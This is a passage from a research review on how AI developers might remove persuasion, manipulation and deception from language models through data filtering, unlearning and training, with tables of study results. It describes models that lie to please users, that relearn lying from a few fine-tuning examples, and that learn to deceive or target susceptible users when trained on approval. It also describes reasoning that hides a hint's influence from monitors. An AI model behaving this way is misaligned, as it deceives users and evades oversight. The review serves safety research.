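Filtering has worked much less well against harmful behaviour than against hazardous knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web text for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. After ordinary safety training, all the models were trained a little further on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

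| Training text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten with explanations and context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus essays on why the requests are wrong | 20.0% |

Strict filtering made the models slightly worse, by five points. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. But the difference is fairly small, and the strictly filtered model also missed a lot of ordinary knowledge, which may have affected its behaviour in other ways. The gains from adding text are larger and more convincing. Adding warning tags to harmful passages as well, and generating answers in a way that avoids whatever the model associates with the tags, lowered the figure to about 8%.

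Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text to the training data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web pages mixed with up to 25% posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, then tried to make the models polite. The table gives toxicity out of 100 on one of their two tests.

| Treatment after training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
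|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |
| Training on preferred answers | 39 | 27 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues found that it also had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, so steering could target toxicity more precisely. The benefit was greatest at about 10% 4chan text and shrank above that. The models with 4chan text had also trained on somewhat more text overall, and strong steering damaged their ordinary language more than it damaged the clean model's. Weak steering did little damage to either, and it still left the models with 4chan text less toxic than the clean one.

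O'Brien and colleagues tried to explain why filtering worked for biology but failed here. They retested one of Maini and colleagues' filtered models and found that variants of it were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones, and that a prompt full of examples could make them misbehave. They hypothesize that developers can filter out scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small number of documents, while a tendency, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, does not require precise knowledge. A model would therefore need exposure to harmful material only when the aim is to control a tendency. They call this speculation, and nobody has yet tested it by filtering for both kinds of target in the same model.

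The hypothesis fits some parts of persuasion quite well. The disposition to manipulate is a tendency, so filtering out manipulative text might make it harder to control. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should instead keep some of that text, label it, and later train the model against manipulation. A playbook of manipulation techniques is closer to a laboratory protocol, because it is knowledge rather than a tendency.

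Persuasion is a skill, not a tendency or a set of precise facts. It also doesn't come from a small number of documents, which seems to be the condition that matters most for filtering. Even a filter that removed only dishonest persuasion might fail, because harmless examples may be enough to produce harmful persuasion. *Emergent Persuasion* reports that a model fine-tuned on harmless examples of persuasion began arguing for plainly harmful claims in 4% of cases, up from none. The increase is small, and it is a change in what the model tends to do more than in how well it persuades.

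### Entanglement and the retain cost

Researchers have long assumed that unlearning does more damage to the knowledge a model should keep when that knowledge is entangled with what is being removed. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models with different degrees of entanglement, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to forget.

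In every layer of each model, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other processing units for biology. During the special phase of training, biology articles trained only this reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network had to process them without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. The six models spent 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their training in this phase. The more time a model spent in it, the more its activations on biology differed from those on other subjects.

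The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared retain cost at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the model's error on biology text. The last column compares the most disentangled models with the model that had only ordinary training.

| Method | What it does | Reduction in retain cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the error on biology, especially where the model is confident, and lowers it on other text | About 4 times |
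| RMU | Pushes activations on biology in random directions | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other text while moving the weights far from where they started | About 1.3 times |

The result for the third method could be due to chance, since the error bars overlap. RMU did so little damage before that even a fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms, and one of the more entangled models did about as well under it as the disentangled ones. Wybitul and colleagues also note that their training may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. But they used the same data and unlearning methods throughout, so their experiment is much better evidence than the earlier comparisons, which varied one or the other. Entanglement is probably one cause of the damage.

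The damage was greater in subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than in distant ones. It is hard to think of a subject distant from persuasion, since teaching, negotiation, customer service, fiction and ordinary conversation would all be close to it.

A developer could try the same training on persuasion, but it requires labeled text. Wikipedia's classifier had already sorted the articles by topic, and biology made up about 3.7% of the text, but some biology remained in articles with other labels. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that this is why medicine, chemistry and similar subjects drifted slightly away from the other subjects during training. Most of the text relevant to persuasion might have no label, and the network would go on learning persuasion everywhere.

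Li and colleagues' work gives one reason to be more hopeful. They define the entanglement of a feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

where each v is the direction, of length 1, that represents a feature inside the network. A value of 0 means that the feature has a direction of its own, and 1 means that it shares a direction completely with some other feature. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and it became less so as the researchers added more examples of it. Persuasion is anything but rare in web text. If the same holds in large models, persuasion may already have a fairly distinct representation, which would help explain why Jaipersaud and colleagues could detect it with a simple probe.

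This would favour steering or unlearning over filtering. A filter that deleted most persuasive text could leave a model with a concept of persuasion that is weaker but more entangled with other concepts, so later attempts to suppress it would do more damage. This is a guess based on a toy model and one experiment on toxicity, but it is worth testing because, if it is right, a partly successful filter could be worse than none.

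### What a filter for persuasion would delete

The amount of persuasive text to remove can be estimated. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used small classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 formats and 24 topics. They had no label for persuasion, but seven of the formats often contain it. The table uses their measurements for each format's share of the corpus, but the fraction of each format that is persuasive is an assumption, made only to show how the calculation works.

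| Format | Share of corpus (measured) | Part that persuades (assumed) | Share of corpus to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 30% | 6.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 80% | 9.2% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 40% | 3.3% |
| Essays, editorials and other non-fiction | 6.6% | 40% | 2.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 90% | 2.0% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 60% | 1.1% |
| Fiction, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | 20% | 0.4% |
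| Total | 55.3% | | 25.5% |

A filter that deleted all seven formats would remove more than half of the corpus. A perfect filter that deleted only the persuasive text in them would remove about a quarter, or 51 billion tokens. Neither filter would remove press releases, news reports or transcripts of speeches, which Wettig and colleagues count separately.

The science and technology topic makes up 4.1% of the same corpus. If we assume that one laboratory subject accounts for a hundredth of that, a perfect filter for the subject would delete 0.041% of the corpus, or 82 million tokens. The persuasive text is about 620 times larger, and would still be about 310 times larger if every assumed percentage in the table were halved.

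Real filters make mistakes. If s is the share of the corpus that a filter is meant to delete, r the fraction of this that it catches, and f the fraction of innocent text that it deletes by mistake, then

share deleted = r·s + f·(1 − s)

share of the corpus that is unwanted and stays in = (1 − r)·s

Assume that both filters catch 95% of their target and wrongly delete 5% of everything else.

| | Persuasion | One laboratory subject |
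|---|---|---|
| Target | 51 billion tokens | 82 million tokens |
| Share of corpus deleted | 28% | 5% |
| Target text left in | 2.6 billion tokens | 4.1 million tokens |

Nearly everything the laboratory filter deletes is harmless. This is realistic, since O'Brien and colleagues deleted 5% to 9% of their documents to remove a few subjects in biology, and their models did not get noticeably worse. The persuasion filter deletes less than six times as much text as the laboratory filter.

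The filters differ more in how much of the target text they leave in the data. The laboratory filter leaves 4.1 million tokens, scattered through documents that mostly mention the subject in passing. The persuasion filter leaves 2.6 billion, about two-thirds the size of the English Wikipedia text that Wybitul and colleagues used to train their models. GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases, so a large model could presumably learn a lot about persuasion from 2.6 billion tokens. To leave as little text as the laboratory filter does, the persuasion filter would have to remove 99.99% of its target text.

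Deleting this text might hurt a model less than its volume suggests. Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mix of text formats that would give models the best scores on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The mix they found contained almost no advertisements, user reviews or fiction, and less than half the usual share of product pages. Models with about a billion parameters averaged 53.4% on nine tests when trained on this mix, compared with 51.6% when trained on the original corpus. A developer could apparently remove much of the web's most overt sales text without lowering a model's test scores.

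But the same mixture contained far more tutorials and academic writing, which probably account for most of the improvement. It also still contained plenty of blogs and comment sections. The score fell from 49.9% to 47.4% on Social IQa, one of the nine tests, which covers people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. A drop that size in one small model may be noise, though one would expect this kind of loss in a model trained on fewer stories and opinions. None of the tests measured how well a model holds a conversation.

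### Removing persuasion itself

Nobody seems to have filtered persuasion out of a model's training data, or unlearned it, and then measured how well the model persuades people. Such a study could exist under another name. Unlearning experiments on deception come fairly close, but they measure what models say instead of what listeners believe afterward.

The closest experiment with human participants added persuasive ability to a model rather than removing it. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been altered to refuse less. It still refused to make text more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. They then trained it on pairs of claims and persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments for the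 same claim. In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, such as whether to keep the penny, and gave their opinions before and after.

The model trained on persuasive arguments changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the model trained only on conspiracy websites. The last stage of training added almost nothing. These results are some evidence that training on a particular body of text can affect how persuasive a model is. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear gain from fine-tuning.

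The experiment did not test Llama as it was before the conspiracy training. That training may have made its writing worse, and the training on arguments may only have repaired the damage. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, although similar models have reliably changed opinions elsewhere, which suggests that the experiment was not very sensitive to ordinary persuasion. Even without these problems, the result would show only that extra examples help.

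Anyone who tried to remove persuasion would also have to decide what belongs in the retain set. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) is about reducing manipulation, but its scoring guide for helpfulness lists emotional appeals, storytelling and memorable phrasing as parts of a persuasive answer, and includes persuasive presentation among the things that can earn full marks. A filter or an unlearning method would therefore need examples that separate persuasion from manipulation. A developer who put every persuasive text in the forget set would be training the model to do poorly by that standard.

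The missing experiment would compare a model trained without persuasive text to an otherwise identical model trained with it. This would be expensive but feasible, since O'Brien and colleagues' models are close in size to the small Llama model that changed people's opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Both models should be trained on the same number of tokens, with neutral text on the same subjects replacing whatever the filter removes. Otherwise the filtered model might be less persuasive only because it had learned less about those subjects.

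## Removing the disposition to deceive while keeping the knowledge

A model that lies to please its user often has the true answer in its weights and would give it if asked neutrally. A developer can't fix this by deleting a fact, and deleting the true answer would only turn the lie into a mistake. The unwanted part is the disposition to lie, which is a link between a situation and a response.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove such links from two open 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reader can sometimes see a plan to lie in that reasoning.

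### Collecting a model's own lies

When someone asks QwQ neutrally where Concorde was assembled, it correctly answers Filton, in England. Tang and Khanna's pressured version adds a wrong guess from the user and a system prompt, which is the text a company uses to set up a model before the user's first message. This system prompt tells the model that its most important objective is to keep the user happy by agreeing with whatever they believe. In its reasoning, QwQ restated the right answer and then decided to confirm the guess anyway.

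This contrast is what Tang and Khanna ask the model to forget. Each example in their forget set contains:

- a question, x;
- a context with pressure, c⁺, and a neutral one, c⁻;
- the model's dishonest answer under pressure, y_D;
- the model's honest answer in the neutral context, y_H, with the reasoning that led to it, t_H.

The researchers kept an example only if the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but asserted the user's false claim under pressure. They would have dropped QwQ's Concorde example if both answers had been wrong, because the model would not have known the fact, or if both had been right, because there would have been nothing to unlearn.

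A smaller group of examples came from MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. In one, the system prompt assigns the model the role of a public relations representative for Purdue Pharma, and a journalist asks whether the company misled doctors and patients about the risks of OxyContin. The DeepSeek model answered no in that role and yes under an ordinary prompt.

The filter kept 18% of the flattery examples for the DeepSeek model and 37% for QwQ, and about a tenth of the MASK examples for each model. In a preliminary test without the instruction to please the user, only 2% to 3% of the DeepSeek model's answers counted as lies, and its reasoning contained no stated intention to deceive. The study therefore mostly covers lies that a system prompt encouraged.

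### Three ways to train on the lies

Below, π(y | x, c) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer y, and π₀ is the corresponding probability for the original model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a standard unlearning method, makes the lie less likely:

L = −(2/β) · log σ(−βr), where r = log π(y_D | x, c⁺) − log π₀(y_D | x, c⁺)

Here r is negative if the lie has become less likely since training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how soon the loss levels off. Once r is far below zero, the loss is close to zero whatever the model outputs instead of the lie. The weakness of suppression is that no term in the formula rewards telling the truth.

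Counterfactual distillation supplies a replacement. It trains the model to produce, under pressure, the reasoning and answer that it gave without pressure:

L = −mean log π(t_H, y_H | x, c⁺)

If this worked perfectly, the model would behave under pressure exactly as the original does in a neutral conversation. But the honest reasoning came from a conversation without pressure, so it contains no reference to pressure.

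Tang and Khanna designed PACT, short for pressure-aware counterfactual training, to fix this. It changes the reasoning and adds a second term:

L = −mean log π(a + t_H, y_H | x, c⁺) − mean log π(w | s, u)

The new element a is a short passage at the start of the reasoning, in which the model writes that the system prompt tells it to agree, that the user has suggested an answer, and that it will work the question out on its merits. The second term, a retain set, trains the model to keep giving w, the original model's response to a harmless system prompt s and a user's message u. The researchers started from 390 such system prompts, which covered formatting rules, personas and secrets, and used none of them in the tests.

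### How much deception the training removed

The researchers tested the models on new questions, 120 for the DeepSeek model and 286 for QwQ, and sampled three answers to each. A program flagged answers that asserted the user's false claim, and Anthropic's Claude checked the flagged answers. An answer counted as deceptive only if the same model did not make the same claim when asked neutrally.

| Model | Training | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, of 30 | Harmless system instructions followed | Agreement with a user who is right |
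|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek | NPO | 25.0% | 25 | 82.6% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek | Distillation | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek | PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% | 52.8% |
| QwQ | None | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| QwQ | NPO | 2.5% | 18 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| QwQ | Distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| QwQ | PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% | 77.0% |

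After PACT, each model lied on only three questions. The improvement is probably larger than the table shows, because the program missed some of the original models' lies. Claude read 60 of their unflagged answers and found a lie in 25. Under pressure, the PACT models were right 49% and 73% of the time, almost exactly as often as without pressure, compared with 7% and 5% for the original models under pressure.

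The 49% also shows that some of the DeepSeek model's knowledge was shaky. The filter had kept only questions the model could answer, yet when the researchers asked the original model again in a neutral context, it was usually right on only 47% of them. In some cases where the model seemed to lie about a fact it knew, it may have been closer to abandoning a guess.

NPO's low figure for QwQ is misleading. Claude checked 25 flagged answers and found that 20 had dropped the false claim but kept the flattery, with phrases such as "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!" This is to be expected, because NPO penalises a particular lie and doesn't constrain the rest of the answer.

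Tang and Khanna ran their tests of wider effects on the distilled models, which learned the same answers as the PACT models. The training transferred well to other kinds of flattery. With no system prompt and only the user's mistaken guess, training cut deception from 8.8% to zero in QwQ and from 16.9% to 3.9% in the DeepSeek model. Deception also stayed low under reworded instructions that the models had never seen. When the user kept pushing over three turns, QwQ's rate was 3%, down from 77% before training, though the DeepSeek model still gave in 10% of the time.

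Transfer to other kinds of lying was weaker. On new MASK questions, the rate of lying in an assigned role fell from 44% to 21% in QwQ and from 35% to 18% in the DeepSeek model. In a simulated trading job, most of the distilled models made fewer insider trades, but those that did trade on inside information were no less likely to conceal it.

Tang and Khanna trained QwQ on 90 MASK examples alone, with no examples of flattery, and its flattering lies still fell from 66.6% to 7.4%. This suggests that different kinds of lies have something in common, and it fits Luikham's finding that steering against one kind of lie also reduced another. But the concealment result is a reason not to expect the same from every kind of deception.

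### Context blindness

Distillation removed lies about as well as PACT did, but the distilled models largely stopped using their system prompts, a problem Tang and Khanna call context blindness. The usual tests would not have revealed this, because scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by less than a point or rose.

The clearest example is a test of keeping secrets. The researchers wrote 30 system prompts that each gave the model a role and something to hide, such as a surprise party, a medical confidence or the ending of a story. The two original models kept 28 and 27 of the secrets, while the distilled models kept two each. The distilled models usually failed by dropping the role. For example, a model told to play a friend who knew about the surprise party would answer like an outside assistant and list the party among the possibilities.

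QwQ also followed harmless instructions less often after distillation. It had always obeyed a system prompt telling it never to use commas, but afterward it obeyed only 20% of the time. The share of its reasoning that mentioned the user fell from almost 100% to 34%. MMLU and GSM8K could not detect these changes because their questions come without a system prompt.

Keeping a secret is one of several cases in which people want a model to mislead someone or say things that aren't true. Tang and Khanna also tested role-play, fiction, bluffing in games, arguing an assigned side in a debate, and playful requests such as "wrong answers only". Distillation did almost no harm here, as the distilled models and the originals all failed on at most three of 50 such prompts. A developer can apparently train a model not to lie to its user and still have it write a convincing liar in a novel. However, they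 tested the full PACT models only on secrets, so the evidence for fiction and games comes from related versions.

The severity of context blindness also depends on the training examples. In a control experiment, the researchers distilled QwQ on a set with only seven MASK examples instead of 90, and it kept 20 of the 30 secrets instead of two. Perhaps the MASK examples, which reward the model for stepping out of an assigned role, teach it to ignore roles in general. But the DeepSeek model kept only five secrets after the same change, so this can't be the whole explanation.

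PACT restored the models' ability to keep secrets and follow harmless instructions to roughly its original level, and tests of the method's parts show that most of this practical repair comes from the retain set. With the new reasoning but no retain set, the models mentioned the pressure almost every time, yet kept only six and nine secrets. With the retain set but the old reasoning, they kept 24 and 26, followed instructions as well as they had originally, and were still rarely deceptive. Any developer could add a retain set to ordinary distillation.

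The new reasoning mainly restores the mention of pressure, which matters to anyone who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. However, it does this by training the model to write a few stock sentences. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that nobody has tested whether a monitor could detect pressure from these sentences as reliably as from the original reasoning.

### Ignoring people who are right

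Even after PACT, the models agreed less often with a user who suggested the correct answer, as the distilled models did. QwQ's agreement fell only from 95% to 91% on questions it could answer alone, but from 82% to 30% on questions it could not. The DeepSeek model's agreement fell from 96% to 77% on the first kind of question and from 81% to 25% on the second.

Tang and Khanna regard this as a change of policy rather than a loss of ability. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and the original models also accepted about half of the false suggestions on such questions. That defence is fair for those questions, but it doesn't explain the DeepSeek model's 19-point drop on questions it could answer. Tang and Khanna's overall score for what a model retains excludes this measure, so PACT's high overall scores are somewhat generous.

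Other attempts to train away flattery have had the same side effect. The most direct comparison comes from Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They applied four versions of it to two small models, then tested them with right and wrong hints. On questions the models would otherwise have got wrong, right and wrong hints lost about the same amount of influence. Training that took account of whether the hint was right did not solve the problem and mostly just weakened the whole effect.

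Earlier tests could not have detected this. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to users' mistaken suggestions without lowering its MMLU score. But in their sycophancy tests the user always suggested a wrong answer, so a model that ignored its users completely would have scored very well.

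In Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, the models received actual evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage naming the composer of a violin concerto. Training Llama 3.1 8B to stand by correct answers reduced unjustified changes of mind by 33 points on a fact-checking dataset, but it also reduced justified corrections by 54 points. The same training improved both behaviors on questions about obscure people and works, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The trade-off appeared on three of four datasets for each of three models, though some of the losses were small. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, gave in more often after the training. Training models both to resist unjustified changes and to accept justified corrections helped, but every model still had at least one dataset where the two did not improve together.

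When a model gives in to users about facts, it may be learning from context in the ordinary way. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took two small models and set to zero the 1,000 weights in each that most supported giving in to users, about one weight in ten million. The models then gave in less, even under kinds of pressure that weren't used to choose the weights, and they read, reasoned and wrote code about as well as before. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers chose 1,000 weights using only examples of reliable sources, about a third were also in the first set.

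The same pattern appears across commercial models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus's apparent independence came partly from rejecting correct suggestions.

Shapira and colleagues also told models that only a private grader would see their answers. The models followed the user's mistaken belief about as often as when the user would see the answers, so they don't seem to have been seeking approval. If so, much everyday flattery about facts is excessive trust in the user, and reducing it would do little about manipulation. In Tang and Khanna's Concorde example, by contrast, the model states the truth in its reasoning and then says something else to please someone.

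Training can also hide an influence without removing it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a hint still changed a model's answer after standard consistency training, the model mentioned the hint much less often than before. Their alternative method samples 128 answers to a question with the hint and 128 without it, and rewards the model for choosing the hinted answer equally often in both cases. The reward ignores the reasoning, so it gives the model no direct incentive to hide the hint's influence. Models trained this way mostly kept mentioning the hint, although one did so less often for the kind of hint used in training.

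### Bringing the lies back with ten examples

Tang and Khanna also simulated an attacker by training the open models to lie again, one example at a time. The table gives the percentage of new questions on which the program flagged a lie.

| Stage | DeepSeek | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 71.1% |
| After PACT | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| Then ten steps on lies from the forget set | 78.6% | 59.3% |
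| Or ten steps on lies about unrelated questions | 77.7% | 71.8% |

Further training also tends to bring back unlearned knowledge, but ten examples is very few, and the attacker doesn't need the original ones. PACT resisted this attack no better than distillation did.

The researchers also gave the same ten examples to the original models. On questions these models had answered honestly under pressure, they lied only 31% and 44% of the time after seeing the examples. This suggests that the examples restored an old behavior in the trained models rather than teaching them a new one. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since the original models may have been unusually confident about the questions they had answered honestly under pressure.

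Activations in the distilled models support the same conclusion. Tang and Khanna found the direction that separated the activations of pressured prompts from those of neutral ones. In an early layer, this direction had hardly changed, so the model still represented the pressure. Near the end of the network, the activations of pressured prompts had moved from far on one side to far on the other. The training seems to have added a late correction to the original process, like the thin "wrapper" that fine-tuning tends to leave. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that after consistency training, a few attention heads that carry hints to the answer still accounted for 60% to 91% of the errors that hints caused.

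Those heads already do this job when pre-training ends. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of three families of open models, likewise traces sycophancy mainly to pre-training and the supervised fine-tuning that follows. It reports that models were, on average, about as sycophantic before training on people's preferences as after it. If so, a late correction would work against something the model learned early.

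Ordinary further training did not bring the lies back. After 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions, the distilled models lied on only 2% and 6% of questions.

Tang and Khanna also tried to harden the removal. At each step of the unlearning, they simulated an attacker taking 16 steps towards lying, and then trained the model to be honest from the resulting weights θ*:

L = L_distillation − 4 · [log π(y_H | x, c⁺; θ*) + log π(y_H | x, c⁻; θ*)]

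This took ten times as much computation. After an attacker trained the hardened models on ten examples, they lied on only 11% and 4% of questions. With 25 examples, QwQ went back to lying on 86%. Ten examples were enough to restore much of the lying in both models if the attacker trained three times as fast as the simulated attacker.

Hardening also made context blindness worse. Compared with ordinary distillation on the same examples, it lowered the share of harmless system prompts followed from 64% to 45% in the DeepSeek model and from 89% to 71% in QwQ. The number of secrets kept fell from 20 to two in QwQ but rose from five to 12 in the DeepSeek model. Nobody has yet combined hardening with PACT, whose retain set might prevent some of this damage.

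A developer can remove the disposition to lie with little loss of the abilities the model should keep. Rewording the prompt does not easily restore the disposition, but a little further training does. Removing it therefore protects people who use a model through a company that controls the weights, but offers little protection once the weights are public.

### Misleading without lying to the user

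The contrastive method needs a claim that someone can mark as false, so it can't detect manipulation that uses only true statements. Suppose a customer asks whether a phone is waterproof, and the model truthfully says that it survived a test in fresh water but omits that salt water will ruin it. The filter would find no contradiction between that answer and the neutral one, so the example would never enter the forget set. Costello and colleagues' model could still promote conspiracy theories when they restricted it to accurate statements, and PACT has no obvious way to prevent that.

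In principle, a developer could compare which facts a model mentions with and without a motive to mislead. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes a similar comparison for politics. The researchers gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had another model look for differences in emphasis, omission and standards of proof. Emphasis can change the impression a reader gets from the same facts. For example, a writer can say that a speech was well received but contained controversial claims, or that it contained controversial claims but was well received.

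They then trained Qwen3 14B with rewards for balance and for helpfulness. Its balance score rose from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness score rose from 52% to 95%. Both rewards were necessary because a model can achieve balance by hedging or refusing everything, and can be helpful by slanting each answer the way the request leans. To discourage hedging and refusals, the researchers multiplied the balance reward by a second helpfulness score, so that a useless answer received no reward even if it was balanced.

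This is encouraging because it covers manipulation that involves no false statement, and the model also became more useful. But the test measures differences between two answers, so a model that used the same tricks for both sides might score quite well while still giving every reader a slanted account. A language model did the scoring, so we can't tell from the study whether readers were less misled. Sales and personal advice would be harder still, since they seldom have a natural opposite to compare with.

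Propaganda that a user openly asks for is a separate problem. One MASK prompt asks for an essay insisting that Michael Jackson faked his death. If the model writes it, the essay deceives later readers, not the user who asked for it. Tang and Khanna's forget set had only five examples of this kind. On new requests of this general type, distillation reduced the share of answers asserting the falsehood from 78% to 57% in the DeepSeek model and from 81% to 57% in QwQ.

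The researchers consider this a question of harm rather than honesty towards the user, and they count fiction and one-sided debating among the abilities worth keeping. That is reasonable for an assistant, but it means a model could be fully honest with someone running an influence operation while writing whatever falsehoods that person asks for.

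## Learning to manipulate from feedback instead of from text

A model could still learn manipulation by trial and error if a filter removed every manipulative document from its training data. In reinforcement learning, which developers already use in post-training, the model varies its replies, a person or a simulated person reacts, and the training algorithm makes the replies that got a good reaction more likely. If replies that happen to make people feel guilty earn better ratings than others, the algorithm will favour them, even if the model has never read a description of a guilt trip.

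Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' reward-model selection, reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the model keeps the new habits in later conversations.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model that already had safety training, and repeated this cycle:

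1. The model answers simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users rate the answers.
3. The researchers label the conversations with especially good or bad ratings as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second group less likely.

They did this in four settings.

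| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking tickets | No mention of a booking error that the user couldn't see | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user trying the activity and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
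| Politics | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

The booking lie shows how little a model needs to learn from feedback. Like the bank clerk's warning, "Your flight is booked" is an ordinary sentence that a filter would have no reason to remove. The ratings only had to change the situations in which the model said it.

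In these first experiments every user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users independent and only a small share gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

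The conversation included a description of each user, so the model didn't have to ask questions to work out who was susceptible. In that respect the task resembles the version of Moore and colleagues' game in which o3 could see its target's beliefs and values. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility and the model had to rely on other differences between the two groups.

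Targeting makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Its written reasoning didn't help much either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into each cycle. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model was getting safer.

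The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter solved the problem. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

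Filtering web text has an advantage here, because the web does not adapt to the filter as a model in training does. As long as manipulation gets better ratings, the algorithm will reinforce whichever kind the filter misses.

### Flattery learned from ratings

The simulated users were language models following instructions, so their ratings may differ from those of real people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case with real ratings. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. One of several changes in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but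 it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings should increase flattery. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a fraction p of the original model's possible replies agree with it. In an idealised version of training,

change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

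Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over the others, and Z is the average over all replies. The reward for a reply is r, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. The formula can be rearranged to give

new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁/m₀

If m₁ is 100 times m₀, training raises the rate at which a model agrees from 1% to about 50%, or from one in a million replies to about one in 10,000. A model that never agreed before training still never will, because 100 times zero is zero.

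Removal could therefore work in principle. If a filter reduced the probability of manipulation to zero, approval alone could not bring it back. But the formula adjusts the probability of each complete reply separately, whereas a neural network generalises. Rewarding a small omission may make a larger one more likely, even if the model would never have produced the larger one at the start. That would fit Williams and colleagues' experiments, in which behaviour grew more extreme.

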